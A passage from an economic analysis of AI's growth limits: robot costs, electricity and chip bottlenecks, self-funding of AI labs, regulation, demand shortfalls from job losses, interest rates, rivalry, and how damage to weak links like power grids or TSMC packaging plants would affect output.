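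Physical work is the largest obstacle. Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that people will probably do for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Robots are also expensive. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a price of about $100,000 for an industrial welding robot. If it loses 15% of its value each year and investors require an 8% return, it costs $23,000 a year to use, before repairs and electricity. That is less than an American worker earns but several times what a worker on $300 a month earns. If the required return rises to 11%, the annual cost rises to $26,000. Costly credit would therefore delay robots most in countries where wages are low.

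### Whether AI pays for its own growth

An AI company that can pay for its next models out of revenue depends much less on interest rates and investor sentiment. Cunningham and colleagues find that the leading laboratories still depend largely on investors. OpenAI spends about twice what it earns, while Anthropic is close to covering its operating costs but has promised to spend far more.

AI companies could eventually pay for their growth from revenue. Their revenue has roughly tripled each year, while the world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If a company already covered its costs and its revenue kept tripling, it could expand its computing power nearly that fast even if chips never became cheaper. But investors have to cover a company's losses until it reaches that point, so a financial crisis in the next few years could stop a company that would later have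 been able to fund itself.

### Power, chips and workers

AI would escape many of the limits if it could relieve the shortages that hold it back. Electricity is the hardest case, because an input that is a small part of costs can become the main limit on output. Suppose that electricity accounts for 5% of an economy's costs and the elasticity is again 0.5:

output = 1 ÷ (0.95/everything else + 0.05/electricity)

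At first, doubling the electricity supply raises output by less than 3%. If AI makes everything else a hundred times as plentiful while the electricity supply stays the same, output rises only 17-fold. Doubling the electricity supply would then raise output by over 70%.

The growth of AI is already putting pressure on the power supply. If computing power grows 3.3-fold a year and chips do 40% more work per unit of electricity each year, AI's electricity use grows about 2.4-fold a year, or tenfold in under three years. Utilities cannot build power stations and transmission lines that quickly, and by 2025 US utilities had committed to less than half the capacity that data centre developers wanted.

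AI can reduce the shortage by using computing power more efficiently. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a company needs only a third as much computing power, and so about a third as much electricity, to train a model as good as last year's. So far, companies have mostly used such savings to train better models, so their electricity use has kept rising. But during an energy crisis, they could use the savings to keep existing services running.

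AI may also help engineers design better chips and plan electricity grids, but people still have to build them. AI's effect on labour shortages is mixed. Barhoumi and colleagues describe research in which AI takes over work that people can do on a computer, so more people look for physical jobs. In time this could provide more electricians for data centres. Wages may rise at first as AI makes the economy more productive, then fall if too many people compete for physical jobs while the number of machines and buildings stays the same.

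### Speed and permission

AI's gains also have to arrive before the damage from a shock becomes permanent. Forecasts of how fast AI will advance vary widely. In a 2025 survey, experts gave a 20% chance that progress in effective computing power, which combines chips and algorithms, would become three times as fast by 2029, while forecasters with strong records gave it 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Even if such a system exists by then, firms would still need time to use it and to build the equipment it requires.

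Governments could stop AI from reaching its potential even if the technology succeeds. Erdil and Besiroglu think governments are unlikely to hold it back for decades, because the economic and military rewards of a technology that could multiply output are so large. They compare AI regulation to nuclear arms control, which slowed the spread of weapons but did not prevent it. They also note that England banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers got around the bans and England had repealed them by the 1840s.

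The comparison with England is less convincing for data centres, which nobody can hide or smuggle. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. Over three years, developers cancelled projects worth $85 billion because of such opposition. The $85 billion is about an eighth of what the four largest technology companies plan to invest in 2026 alone, so opposition has slowed the build-out only slightly. A government can act faster, as the American order to Anthropic in June showed. A ban in one country would mainly move AI's gains elsewhere, but restrictions in both the United States and China would affect almost everyone.

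### Job losses and missing customers

Very capable AI could also weaken the economy. If workers lose income, companies may be able to produce more than people can afford to buy.

Suppose workers receive $60 of every $100 of income and spend 95% of it, while company owners receive $40 and spend half. Together they buy $77 worth of goods and services, leaving $23 worth that someone else has to buy. AI then makes it possible to produce $110 worth, but workers and owners now receive $55 each. They buy about $80 worth, leaving about $30 worth for someone else to buy.

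Companies can fill the gap in demand by investing, and governments by spending more. While the AI boom lasts, data centres absorb much of the extra output from AI. If investors lose confidence, that output may go unsold, and firms will lay off more people. A central bank would normally respond by cutting interest rates, but it might be unable to if a war was causing inflation.

Barhoumi and colleagues consider AI's effect on prices uncertain, because AI increases supply and investment while job losses reduce consumption. Governments could also give some of the owners' gains to people who would spend more of the money. In the example, moving $10 from owners to workers would raise consumption by $4.50, more than half of what is needed to restore the original $23 gap.

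The number of jobs lost depends on which tasks AI takes over. Barhoumi and colleagues describe research by David Autor and Neil Thompson on this point. Satellite navigation took over the most expert part of a taxi driver's job, knowing the streets, so more people could become drivers, but wages stagnated or fell. Proofreading software took over the easier part of the work, so fewer proofreaders had jobs, but those who remained earned more. Consumer spending may therefore hold up better than you would expect from a simple count of automated tasks.

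### Higher interest rates and sharper rivalry

Faster growth could make credit much more expensive. If investors expected growth of 10% instead of 2%, real interest rates would rise by about 4 percentage points, based on the link that Chow and colleagues found. In the earlier example, this would increase the user cost of chips by 15% and of a building by about 60%. These figures are only a rough guide because the evidence comes from much smaller changes. Still, higher rates would again discourage investment in power stations more than investment in chips.

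The prospect of rapid growth would also give governments more reason to hold back their rivals. When economies grow by 4% a year, a country six months behind the leader produces about 2% less. At 26% a year, the rate at which output grows tenfold in a decade, it produces about 11% less. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even a small technical lead could turn into a large difference in power. A government that expects to fall behind might be more willing to cut off minerals or chips, even at a high cost to its own economy. Barhoumi and colleagues add that competition for energy and raw materials could increase these tensions.

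### Attacks on the weakest link

Jones points out that weak links may increase the dangers of AI even as they delay its benefits. Someone who damages one essential link can stop the whole chain. For example, a criminal who uses AI to hack the financial system could seriously harm an economy in which everything else works well.

The electricity example shows how this danger can grow. If an attack cuts the electricity supply by half before AI has changed anything, output falls by 5%. If everything else has become a hundred times as plentiful, the same attack reduces output by 46%. A real power cut would do more damage in both cases, because firms cannot quickly replace electricity with anything else. Even after the second attack, the economy would produce nine times as much as it did before AI, so people would be far richer than they are now despite a much deeper recession.

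An attack on TSMC's packaging plants in Taiwan would be much worse than one on even the largest American data centre. By Epoch AI's figures, that data centre has about 1.2 million H100 equivalents, only 5% of the computing power that Nvidia produces in 2026. Destroying it would badly hurt its owner, but other companies could continue. TSMC's plants package about 90% of advanced chips. If they were destroyed, existing AI services would keep running, but companies could add little computing power until the plants were rebuilt.
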